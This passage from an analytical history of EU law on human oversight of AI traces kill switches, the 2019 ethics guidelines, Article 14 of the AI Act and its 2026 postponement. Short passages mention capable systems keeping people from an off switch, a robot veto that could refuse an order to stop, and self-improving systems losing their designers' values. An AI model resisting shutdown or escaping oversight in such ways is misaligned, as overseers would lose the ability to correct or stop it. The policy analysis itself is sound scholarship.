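The press coverage of the committee's vote reflected none of this. AFP's *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) described a switch that would let people shut down a robot "at the smallest sign of danger", considerably more than the licence requires. The agency also quoted Delvaux's warning, from an interview with the news site EurActiv, of an "apocalyptic scenario where robots turn on their human masters", although the text the committee had just approved omitted the draft's warning about losing control. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial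 intelligence* lists other headlines from the same day, including Politico's "MEPs fear the rise of the robots".

By the plenary vote in February, journalists had mostly moved on to other parts of the report. The Register's *MEPs in 'urgent' call for new laws on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2017) led with liability for self-driving cars, and the German broadcaster DW covered liability and the legal status of robots. Agence Europe led with Parliament's refusal to consider a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to robots. Delvaux was bitterly disappointed and blamed the refusal on a "coalition of the right".

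The most controversial proposal was to make robots legal persons. In the draft, Delvaux had asked the Commission to explore giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to make good any damage they cause. The adopted version no longer mentions rights and suggests such a status only "in the long run", as one option for the Commission to study alongside compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

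Members from several political groups still attacked the idea, according to the European Parliament's multilingual record of the debate, also published under the Hungarian title *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017). Charanzová called it pure science fiction. Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, objected that it would free manufacturers and users from all responsibility. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, held up a cheap novel and said the report was no different. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Socialist, replied that companies have legal personality too.

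Nevejans had already answered Regner's point. She argued that a company can act in law only because people represent it. If a person also represents the robot, electronic personhood adds complexity and achieves nothing. If no one does, the law would be treating a machine without a will of its own as an independent actor. She thought insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would serve victims much better. Supporters had in mind cases where the damage can't be fully attributed to a human. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian Socialist, gave that reason in his explanation of vote, recorded in the European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017). But a fund could compensate those victims too, without making the robot a person.

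The dispute over electronic personhood took up attention that members might have given to human control. Such personhood concerns who pays after an accident and would not have helped to prevent one. Karima Delli, a French Green, did raise the practical issue behind the kill switch when she asked how people could be sure that a human hand could take back control at the slightest problem. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, did not address her question in his closing speech for the Commission.

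### The Commission's reply

Moedas had given the Commission's main response at the start of the debate, the day before the vote. He welcomed the report but did not promise a law. He said EU legislation already applied to robots, including the Machinery Directive, the general rules on product safety and the GDPR. The Commission was reviewing the directive on liability for defective products and consulting companies and others about autonomous systems. It wanted broader consultation and a thorough analysis before deciding whether new legislation was necessary.

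Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, said he was surprised by how reserved the Commission was. But Moedas had a reasonable case on kill switches, because the existing law for ordinary machinery was stronger than the line in the charter. His answer was less convincing on paragraph 3 and recital Q, since neither machinery law nor the GDPR guaranteed human control over intelligent machines in general. Parliament drafted its own regulation in 2020, and the AI Act later combined a stop function with other forms of oversight.

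### What an off switch leaves open

People can use an off switch as a last resort without understanding the machine. If a care robot grips a patient's arm too tightly, a nurse can press the switch without knowing whether a sensor or the software has failed. The switch also works for faults the designers never thought of, provided it is separate from whatever failed. An inspector can easily test it by pressing it.

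But a switch does nothing until someone decides to press it. If the same robot gave the patient slightly too little medicine every day, nothing would look wrong, so nobody would press the switch and the patient would get worse. Human oversight includes noticing such errors, but the charter does not assign this task to anyone in particular. Its licence for users tells them to be aware that robots have limitations, but does not tell them to monitor the robots.

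The resolution partly addresses this elsewhere. It calls for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records what they do and the logic behind their decisions. These records would help investigators after an accident, but they would help the nurse only if someone read them while the robot was still in use. The resolution's section on liability also says that people and robots can work together only with both predictability and directability. A kill switch provides a crude form of directability, but without predictability, the person holding it can't tell normal behaviour from the beginning of a failure.

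Even someone who notices the problem may react too late. The resolution calls a driver's reaction time vitally important when a car unexpectedly hands back control, and asks the industry for realistic figures. Switching a machine off also doesn't undo what it has already done. If a farm robot has sprayed weedkiller on the wrong field, switching it off won't save the crop. The charter's code of conduct therefore has a separate clause on reversibility, which describes undoing a robot's last actions as a way to return to a good stage of the work.

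Stopping a device can itself be dangerous. The resolution warns that someone might hack or switch off devices inside a person's body, which could kill the patient. Albrecht gave the example of a hacker who stops a self-driving car on the motorway. A kill switch for a car or an implant therefore needs a safe way of stopping the device. It also needs protection against unauthorised use, which is hard to reconcile with making the switch obvious.

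Nevejans thought a person should always be able to make a robot obey orders, but that the robot should first warn of any danger and should have an "absolute veto" if third parties could be at risk. The veto would protect bystanders from a reckless user, but it would also leave the robot to judge when to disobey. She did not discuss whether it would cover an order to stop. If it did, a robot could refuse to switch off because it had wrongly calculated that stopping would hurt someone.

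The designers' licence assumes that the robot will not stop anyone from pressing the switch. IEEE's December 2016 draft had already questioned this for very capable systems, which might try to keep people away from the switch. The committee shortened recital I, which had originally warned about such systems.

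## Human agency and oversight in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines

After Parliament's 2017 resolution, the Commission chose further consultation over a new law. In June 2018 it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, made up of 52 people from outside the Commission. Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission asked the group for ethics guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations. The guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. They are soft law, though Recital 27 of the AI Act later referred back to their seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight".

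### The group and its draft

Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists about twenty members affiliated with companies or trade associations, including Google, IBM, Airbus and the lobby group DigitalEurope, and slightly fewer with universities and research institutes. Other members came from consumer organisations, trade unions, the digital rights group Access Now and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. A few members had links to the earlier codes. Raja Chatila represented IEEE's ethics initiative, and the investor Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference.

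The group published its draft on 18 December 2018. DataEthics' *EC high level AI expert group publishes first draft of ethics guidelines* reported an initial comment deadline of 18 January, but the consultation ran until 1 February and drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). After meeting representatives of the member states, the group delivered a revised text in March. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) states that the guidelines build in particular on the work of the European Group on Ethics and the Fundamental Rights Agency. This is better evidence of the earlier advisers' influence than the Commission's 2018 announcement, although the draft uses their phrase "meaningful human control" only about weapons.

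### From fundamental rights to seven requirements

The group started from the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and worked down to questions that a developer could answer, because it did not want to write yet another list of values. The draft argues, for example, that people have inherent worth, so they should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To make such choices about an AI system, they need enough information, so autonomy requires informed consent.

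The draft relied for its principles on AI4People, a project led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was also a member of the group. The project had compared several ethics codes, including the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and the second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. It sorted their contents under four principles from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, explicability. The project is a documented link between the ethics codes and EU policy, but its sorting removed most of what the codes had specified about human control. For example, the Montreal Declaration's rule that a person should make the final decision does not appear in the draft.

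The final guidelines have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Under the first, AI systems should not unjustifiably subordinate, deceive or manipulate people, and the division of work between people and machines should leave people a meaningful choice. The group inferred from this that people must be able to oversee the work processes in AI systems. The guidelines therefore include oversight in the autonomy principle, before they set out the requirements.

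The group derived seven requirements from its principles, in this order: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. It explained that the principles follow the order of the underlying rights in the Charter, which opens with dignity and freedoms, and that it intended no ranking. Agency and oversight probably come first among the requirements for the same reason, since they derive from the first principle. Their position doesn't mean that oversight outweighs privacy or safety. In the draft, the group had listed ten requirements alphabetically to avoid implying a ranking, so accountability came first.

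### What the requirement contains

The draft had separate requirements for agency and oversight, with confusingly similar names. "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" covered how much freedom to give a machine, while "Respect for (& Enhancement of) Human Autonomy" covered the freedom of the people who use it. The final guidelines combine the two and add a part on fundamental rights.

Suppose a public employment office wants software to recommend training courses to jobseekers. Under the guidelines' section on fundamental rights, if the software could affect those rights, someone should assess the impact before it is built, consider whether the risks can be reduced or justified, and set up a way for outsiders to report problems later.

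Human agency concerns people who deal with the software, such as jobseekers. They should understand it well enough to make informed decisions and, where possible, to challenge it. The software should not steer them by exploiting mental processes they are unaware of. The group also placed the GDPR's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision under agency. The December draft went further and included a right to opt out of direct or indirect AI decision-making. The final guidelines call for an option to deal with a person instead, but only where fundamental rights require it.

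Human oversight concerns the office's staff, who should prevent the software from undermining people's autonomy or causing other harm. Combining oversight with agency makes sense because both limit what a machine may do to people, but having one does not guarantee the other. Staff might catch every faulty recommendation while the software still pressed jobseekers into accepting courses they didn't want. Or jobseekers might be free to refuse any course while nobody noticed that the software never offered the best ones to women.

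### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The guidelines name three ways of organising oversight. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the guidelines describe as often neither possible nor desirable. *Human-on-the-loop* means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. *Human-in-command* means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in a particular situation. They may decide not to use it, set how much discretion staff have, or make sure that someone can override its decisions.

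At the employment office, a caseworker who can change each of the software's recommendations is in the loop. A team that helped design the software and now monitors its results is on the loop. The director who decides that the software may recommend courses but never cut anyone's benefits is in command.

The guidelines' definitions are looser than the usual ones. In Principle's definition of "in the loop" requires a person's conscious involvement before the process can finish, whereas the guidelines require only that a person can intervene. A caseworker who could open every file but never does would satisfy the guidelines' definition. "On the loop" is also weaker than it was in the weapons debate, where Human Rights Watch used the term in 2012 for an operator who could override the weapon. The guidelines mention overriding only under human-in-command, so a team that can watch a system but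 not interrupt it could still count as on the loop, though Sterz and colleagues would not consider that useful oversight.

The term "human-in-command" probably came from the European Economic and Social Committee, a body that represents employers, workers and civil society in EU lawmaking. The committee called for a human-in-command approach to AI in a 2017 opinion. The opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, later sat on the expert group.

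### Less oversight, more testing

The guidelines let developers choose among these arrangements. They add that, all other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. The December draft had tied the same demands to the degree of autonomy "given to an AI system".

The draft had also promised a tailored checklist for automated driving, which the final guidelines don't include, so a driverless bus is a good case for comparing the two versions. One town might put an attendant with a brake on board, while another runs the same bus with no attendant and has one remote operator watch ten buses on screens. Under the final rule, the second town would have to do more. It might have to test the bus for longer in rain and darkness, limit its speed and report every near miss. The draft's rule could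 easily have treated the towns alike, because it graded autonomy mainly by what the machine can do, and both towns use the same machine. The final wording is better on this point, since the second bus is more dangerous when its software fails.

The same example shows three weaknesses in the rule. First, more testing only partly replaces the attendant, who is there largely for situations the engineers didn't think of, such as a flooded underpass or a child's sledge. Second, the rule depends on how much oversight a person can exercise, whether or not they exercise it, so the first town could claim credit for an attendant who has spent six months looking at a phone. Third, the rule sets no minimum level of human control. However little control people have over a system, the rule calls for more testing and stricter governance but never forbids the system.

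### Longer-term concerns

The question of a minimum matters most for systems that people might be unable to control at all. The draft discussed these systems in a subsection called "Potential longer-term concerns", which it described as "highly controversial" among members. The members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were and asked the public for its views.

The subsection began by noting that all current AI was specialised and needed skilled people to specify its targets, which was a fair description in 2018. It then gave three examples of developments that seemed very distant but could do great harm: artificial consciousness, machines that act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. A footnote warned that even if the designers of such a self-improving system had carefully built in human values, nothing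 would ensure that those values lasted through many rounds of self-improvement. The draft recommended spending resources on reducing the uncertainty.

The final guidelines reduced the section to a short paragraph near the end, among examples of opportunities and concerns, although AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reported that it had "disappeared completely". The paragraph still mentions unlikely events with a high impact and calls for regular assessment of these topics. The section's examples are now in a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. The final version omits the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its designers' values.

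Parliament's legal affairs committee had made a similar cut in 2017. The expert group's cut is easier to defend, because its members had openly disagreed and the guidelines were meant for developers building systems. But the deleted footnote contained the draft's clearest explanation of how oversight could fail. A stop button or an attentive caseworker is of limited use if the system's aims change unnoticed.

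### Red lines and the charge of ethics washing

One member, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, objected publicly as soon as the guidelines appeared. He had worked with Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Metzinger writes in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that the list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI systems that people can no longer understand and control. He says the chair asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives and other members then insisted on dropping "red lines" too.

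The December draft already uses only the phrase "critical concerns", so the group must have dropped the term from its public text before the consultation began. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told AlgorithmWatch that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl did not want to comment.

Metzinger called the result *ethics washing*, meaning that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time and to prevent or delay effective regulation. He also thought "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. He was not proud of the compromise, yet he described the guidelines as "the best in the world on the subject". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with him on passages that did not reach the final version. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's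 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared his disappointment and agreed with the charge of ethics washing.

The group had already answered part of this in the draft, which states that the guidelines are neither a substitute for regulation nor meant to deter it. Smuha's article, subtitled "A continuous journey", likewise presents them as one step towards a governance framework. In June 2019 the group's second document recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, one of the uses on Metzinger's list. The final guidelines also contain something close to a red line. If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between conflicting requirements, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. Metzinger (2019) had stressed this point in slides for a European Parliament event three weeks before publication, and had also complained that there were no non-negotiable red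 lines any more. But the developers themselves decide whether a trade-off is acceptable, which makes the clause much weaker than a ban.

These replies did not satisfy the critics. Molavi (2019) responded to Smuha's article by questioning the group's diversity and arguing that effective red lines and law enforcement had to come next. In 2020, Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission's white paper on AI had ignored the Commission's own experts.

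Metzinger made two claims, one about who weakened the text and one about delaying the law. Two members support the first, though both were on the losing side, and companies and their associations were the largest bloc but not a majority. Outsiders can't easily check for conflicts of interest. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. The claim about delay looks weaker in hindsight, since the Commission proposed a binding law two years after the guidelines. That law bans some kinds of social scoring but not AI systems that people can't understand and control.

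### The assessment list

The main argument of the guidelines ends with a list of questions that developers can use to check a system against the seven requirements. The group treated the 2019 version as a trial, and more than 350 organisations tested it and sent comments. In July 2020, as its mandate ended, the group presented the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The European Commission describes it as a self-assessment checklist and also offers it as a web tool.

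On human oversight, ALTAI first asks whether the system is self-learning or autonomous, and whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or in command. It then asks whether the overseers have had specific training, whether the organisation can detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether it has taken extra measures for a self-learning system. Under human agency, ALTAI asks about the risk of automation bias and what the organisation does to prevent it. The December draft's questions on oversight had not raised automation bias.

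Another question is whether the organisation has a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely when needed. The draft asked only whether developers planned a stop button for self-learning or autonomous systems. The 2019 trial version added the safe procedure and asked whether it would end the process completely, end part of it or hand control to a person. Parliament's robotics charter had not specified which of these should happen.

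The questions in the guidelines can help a careful developer find what is missing, but they are less useful when a developer is careless, since that developer can answer yes about a stop button that no employee has permission to press. No authority checks the answers, and a developer who answers no may still release the system.

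## How the principle became Article 14 of the AI Act

The trial of the expert group's assessment list gave the European Commission an argument for a binding law. In its White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020, the Commission reported that existing legislation already reflected some of the group's seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. By 2024 the EU had a regulation that specifically covered all three. The legislators kept human oversight in every draft, but they dropped the strictest versions of the requirement and made the companies that build AI systems responsible for most of the work.

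### The White Paper's four forms of oversight

The White Paper proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI only. It listed "human oversight" among them and left out the "agency" half of the 2019 requirement. How much oversight a system needed would depend on its use and its effects on people, and the Commission gave four examples:

- A person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect. Only a person, for instance, may reject an application for social security benefits.
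- The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as with an automatic refusal of a credit card.
- A person monitors the system while it runs and can deactivate it, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
- The designers build in limits, so that a driverless car stops by itself when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) regard all of these measures as far-reaching and think that the high-risk label left little room for anything milder. Calling them all far-reaching seems too generous. A claimant who can be rejected only by a person is much better protected than a card applicant who has to ask for a review, and the car's built-in limit works in fog without anyone overseeing it. The list allowed legislators to choose the weaker forms, which they mostly did.

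The White Paper also proposed an approach similar to that of product safety law. High-risk AI would go through an objective conformity assessment before sale, which could include testing, inspection or certification. Where possible, this would be part of existing procedures for other products. Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to address the risk. Developers would handle risks from the development phase, and deployers would handle risks during use that developers could not control.

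### Parliament's draft regulation of October 2020

Before the Commission proposed its bill, Parliament voted on 20 October 2020 to request a law on the ethics of AI, by 559 to 44 with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). It attached a complete draft regulation to the request. In the version that the legal affairs committee sent to the plenary, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), Article 7 would require high-risk technologies to guarantee "full human oversight at any time" and allow "full human control to be regained when needed", including by altering or halting them.

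Article 14 distinguishes oversight from control. A person must always supervise the system but need not control it, as long as someone can take over. This resolves the difficulty with Parliament's 2017 demand for control over autonomous robots "at all times".

The first draft was broader. Statewatch's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission* quotes a paragraph that would have required all AI to "allow the retrieval of human control at any time". An amendment from the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss and others, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*, limited this requirement to high-risk AI and to control "when needed". The committee's text includes both restrictions.

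Recital 10 of the draft regulation is more specific about halting. However complex a system was, its deployer or user should at least be able to trigger a "fail-safe shutdown", alter or halt its operation, or return it to an earlier state in which it worked safely. Unlike the 2017 charter, the recital specified, at least roughly, who could use a kill switch and what should happen afterwards. The power applied whenever compliance with EU law or the regulation's ethical principles was at risk, not only in cases of physical danger, so an official could have used it on benefits software that discriminated against single mothers.

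The European Parliament's draft would have bound developers, deployers and users, and national authorities would have assessed high-risk systems themselves. The draft did not explain what made oversight "full". For a program that processes a thousand claims an hour, full oversight might mean that someone reads every file, or only that someone watches the error rate. In a separate resolution on product safety, Parliament asked that human oversight be mandatory by default for high-risk AI products. Neither resolution was legally binding.

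### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, together with its *Impact Assessment* (2021). Article 14 of the proposal required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could "effectively" oversee them during use. It omitted Parliament's word "full" and the White Paper's example of a rejection that only a person may issue. It included a stop button, a power to override, a warning about automation bias, and a rule that two people must confirm a biometric match.

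The Commission took a firmer line in its review of its AI plan, a policy paper in the same package. Griesel and Matschak quote its view that in law enforcement, migration and asylum, AI should never be a stand-alone "decision maker" and that the final decision should always rest with a human. The proposed binding rule, Article 14, required only that a person be able to intervene.

Unlike the ethics guidelines, the proposal made human oversight a safety feature of the product, which the manufacturer had to design, document and check before sale. Inspectors could then examine an interface before it harmed anyone, and one good design would serve every office that bought the software.

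The provider of an AI system is usually absent when someone uses it. Suppose a town buys benefits software with an excellent override function but gives one official 400 cases a day. In an eight-hour shift, the official has 72 seconds for each case, so the design of the override makes little difference. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with this problem poorly. It required users, its term for deployers, to follow the provider's instructions, and mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in a recital. The Commission had also moved away from Parliament's idea of assessment by the authorities, and would instead let providers of most of the listed high-risk systems check their own compliance.

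The deeper problem, according to Griesel and Matschak, is that companies often buy such systems precisely so that the software can decide without people. Effective oversight reduces the saving.

### The Council and Parliament amend the text

In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2021), Belgium also called Article 22 of the GDPR important and suggested testing the proposal with the operators it would bind. The French and Czech presidencies then led the drafting in the Council. According to Griesel and Matschak, each proposed two sets of changes to the oversight rules between January and September 2022.

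The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. It moved the overseer's competence, training and authority from the recital to an article binding users. It also weakened the text by requiring the overseer's abilities to be only "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances, and by exempting police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule where it was disproportionate under EU or national law. Griesel and Matschak leave the Council's drafts out of their comparison because Parliament adopted most of the changes, but it did not adopt this exemption.

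Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023. Its version explicitly required deployers to implement human oversight to the extent that they control the system. The negotiators dropped that provision, which explains the gap that *In Principle* later called an essential defect.

Parliament also wanted a new Article 4a, with general principles for all AI systems, from a shop's chatbot to software for judges. Under the first principle, human agency and oversight, everyone bound by the Act would have had to make their "best efforts" to develop and use AI as a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and remains under appropriate human control.

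Article 4a would have extended the oversight duty less than it appears to. Under its terms, providers of high-risk systems would have complied with the principles by meeting the ordinary requirements, including Article 14, and the principles would have created no new obligations for other systems. The article might still have helped a court interpret the rest of the Act, though it is hard to imagine an authority fining a business under it.

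The negotiators reached agreement in December 2023 and moved the principles to recital 27, which calls them non-binding. The recital attributes its definition of human agency and oversight to the 2019 guidelines, but the wording is almost identical to that of Parliament's Article 4a. It encourages people who write standards and voluntary codes to take the principles into account. According to EUR-Lex, the Act was signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July.

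| Version | What it required | Of whom | For which systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Paper, February 2020 | Oversight suited to the use, from prior human approval to built-in limits | Whoever is best placed to deal with the risk | High-risk uses in high-risk sectors, plus some uses in any sector |
| Parliament's draft regulation, October 2020 | Full oversight at any time; full control regained when needed | Developers, deployers and users | High-risk technologies, by sector and use |
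| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Design that allows effective oversight; two people to confirm biometric matches | Providers; users follow their instructions | High-risk systems: listed uses and regulated products |
| Council's position, December 2022 | The same, where appropriate and proportionate; exemptions from the two-person rule | Providers; users appoint competent overseers | High-risk systems, except listed uses where the output is purely accessory to a decision |
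| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Effective oversight; a general principle of human agency and oversight | Providers; deployers implement oversight; everyone makes best efforts on the principle | High-risk systems; the principle covers all AI |
| Regulation 2024/1689 | Design that allows effective oversight; the principle survives in recital 27 | Providers; deployers appoint competent overseers | High-risk systems |

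### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1, which sets out the basic design duty, is nearly unchanged from the 2021 proposal. Parliament had wanted it to also cover the overseers' knowledge of AI and the investigation of incidents.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements", such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore partly a backstop. Providers must still meet the other requirements, so they cannot train benefits software on bad data and rely on officials to correct the results.

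Paragraph 3 makes the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context, which the 2021 text did not do. The provider may build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure, required only "when technically feasible", might be a screen that prevents an official from rejecting a claim before opening the claimant's documents. A deployer's measure might be a second official rechecking fifty rejections every week. Some providers will probably prefer to write instructions for the deployer, since this costs less than redesigning the software and shifts the daily work to the customer.

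Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, and the negotiators changed this part the most. The 2021 draft required the overseer to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Hardly anyone can do that with a large neural network, including the people who built it. The final text requires a proper understanding of only the relevant capacities and limitations. The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. Griesel and Matschak connect this to explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show why a system produced a result. They trace it back to the 2018 strategy, in which the Commission wanted people to be able to retrace a system's steps.

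The Commission's stop button provision required only that a person be able to interrupt the system. Parliament added that the system must come to a halt "in a safe state", which matters for a device that people depend on while it runs. Parliament also wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk or harm performance. The final text keeps the safe halt but drops the exception. A provider could have used the part about performance to argue against almost any interruption. A provider whose system is more dangerous when stopped can still rely on the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

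Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification. The rule does not cover a phone that checks whether its owner is holding it. The Council added the requirement that the two people confirm the match separately, and Parliament added the requirement that they have the necessary competence, training and authority. Separate confirmation is an improvement because a junior guard who sees that a supervisor has already approved a match is unlikely to object.

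The rule also shows how far product law can regulate a customer's internal procedures. The deployer must not act on an unconfirmed match, but the provider must supply measures to prevent it from doing so. For example, the provider could lock each alert until two employees have logged in and compared the pictures without seeing each other's answers.

Police and border forces are among the most obvious users of such systems, so the Council's exemption removes much of the rule's value. The exemption applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so a force cannot exempt itself. Where it does apply, other provisions of the Act still forbid police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, so one person must be involved even when a second is not required.

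### The deployer's duty in Article 26

Article 26 fills part of the gap that the 2021 proposal left. It requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and to give them the "necessary support". The town with one official and 400 daily cases would struggle to show that it had provided this support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the instructions and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. But they can organise their own staff and resources, and the article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per decision.

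Unlike the ethics guidelines, these rules carry penalties. Providers and deployers who break them face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

A provider might try to avoid the duties by arguing that a person makes the decision and the software only helps. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, but never those that profile people. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The data protection authorities had taken a similar view of token reviewers under the GDPR.

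### Who decides what "effective" means

Article 14 does not define effective oversight or set any measure of it. This is normal in EU product law, where legislators set essential requirements and standards bodies work out the technical detail. Companies do not have to follow the resulting *harmonised standards*, but if a provider follows one whose reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

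In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight. For oversight, it asked for measures that let users understand, monitor, interpret, assess and influence a system's operation. This wording follows Article 14 closely and leaves the difficult work of specifying those measures to the organisations' joint committee on AI. The committee put oversight into a draft standard together with logging and transparency.

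A technical standard can specify how quickly a system must stop, how the screen should show uncertainty, or which overrides the software must record. It is harder to write a standard for whether the overseer will notice a mistake, because that depends on the person, the workload and how often mistakes occur. A standards committee could require providers to plant errors and count how many the overseers catch. It would then have to choose a pass mark, and deciding how many wrongful benefit refusals are acceptable is a political choice as much as a technical one. Standards committees consist largely of experts from industry, who do not answer to voters for such choices as Parliament and the Council do.

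Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that Article 14 requires a capability that regulators can't observe directly. Regulators can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but he considers this poor evidence that the person can override the system when it matters. He is mostly right, though he perhaps underrates what an inspector could learn from override logs or a test with planted errors. The Act doesn't expressly require either for oversight, so inspectors' access to such evidence depends largely on whether the standards require it.

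### The 2026 postponement

The standards were late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms the new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the delay is sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve for products. The delay covers Article 26 as well as Article 14. The wording of Article 14 is unchanged in the consolidated text published by the European Commission. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general date of application also stayed at 2 August 2026.

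In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, but no later than certain dates. The legislators made those latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies can plan for them, but Article 14 will now apply on schedule even if the standard on oversight is unfinished.

The amending law gives practical reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were not ready, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and applying the rules anyway risked raising costs significantly. A small firm that sells recruitment software might have paid consultants to advise on what "effective" meant, then rebuilt its interface when the standard appeared. National authorities might also have interpreted the word differently.

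These reasons apply better to some duties than to others. A town does not need a European standard to choose a competent official and give them enough time, which is most of what Article 26 requires. Many providers could also install an override function without one. The legislators nevertheless postponed all the high-risk duties.

Opponents worried about the people these systems affect. The data protection authorities gave their joint opinion on 20 January 2026. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*, a second-hand account written before the final deal, they warned of a regulatory backslide, and civil society groups saw a weakening of fundamental rights. Until December 2027, a person wrongly ranked last by recruitment software can rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, but not on a rule requiring that someone be able to oversee the software. Bauer adds that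 the Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, and thinks that until late 2027 only contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real.

For some systems the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore launch recruitment software in November 2027 and sell it for years without Article 14 ever applying. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but set none for systems intended for private employers. Frequent software updates may bring many systems under the rules sooner, depending on how strictly authorities define a significant change.

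The amending law also narrows the scope of Article 14. A component whose only purpose is convenience or better performance no longer counts as having a safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. For products under some other safety laws, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including human oversight, where those laws already protect people at least as well. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

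The legislators went further for machinery and removed it from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery law will then have to cover other things an overseer needs besides the emergency stop, such as understanding what the machine's AI can and cannot do.

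## Dignity and safety as reasons to require a human

If a computer refuses a woman's claim for housing benefit, she might complain that nobody listened to her, or that the computer got it wrong. The first complaint reflects the *dignitary rationale*, which holds that institutions owe people human judgement in decisions about them, however accurate the machine. The second reflects the *safety rationale*, which holds that the law should require a human because human supervision prevents harm. Lawmakers often appeal to both at once, but the two support different rules.

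### The argument from dignity

Put as premises, the dignitary argument runs:

1. Anyone who makes a serious judgement about a person owes that person consideration, which means listening to them and answering for the result.
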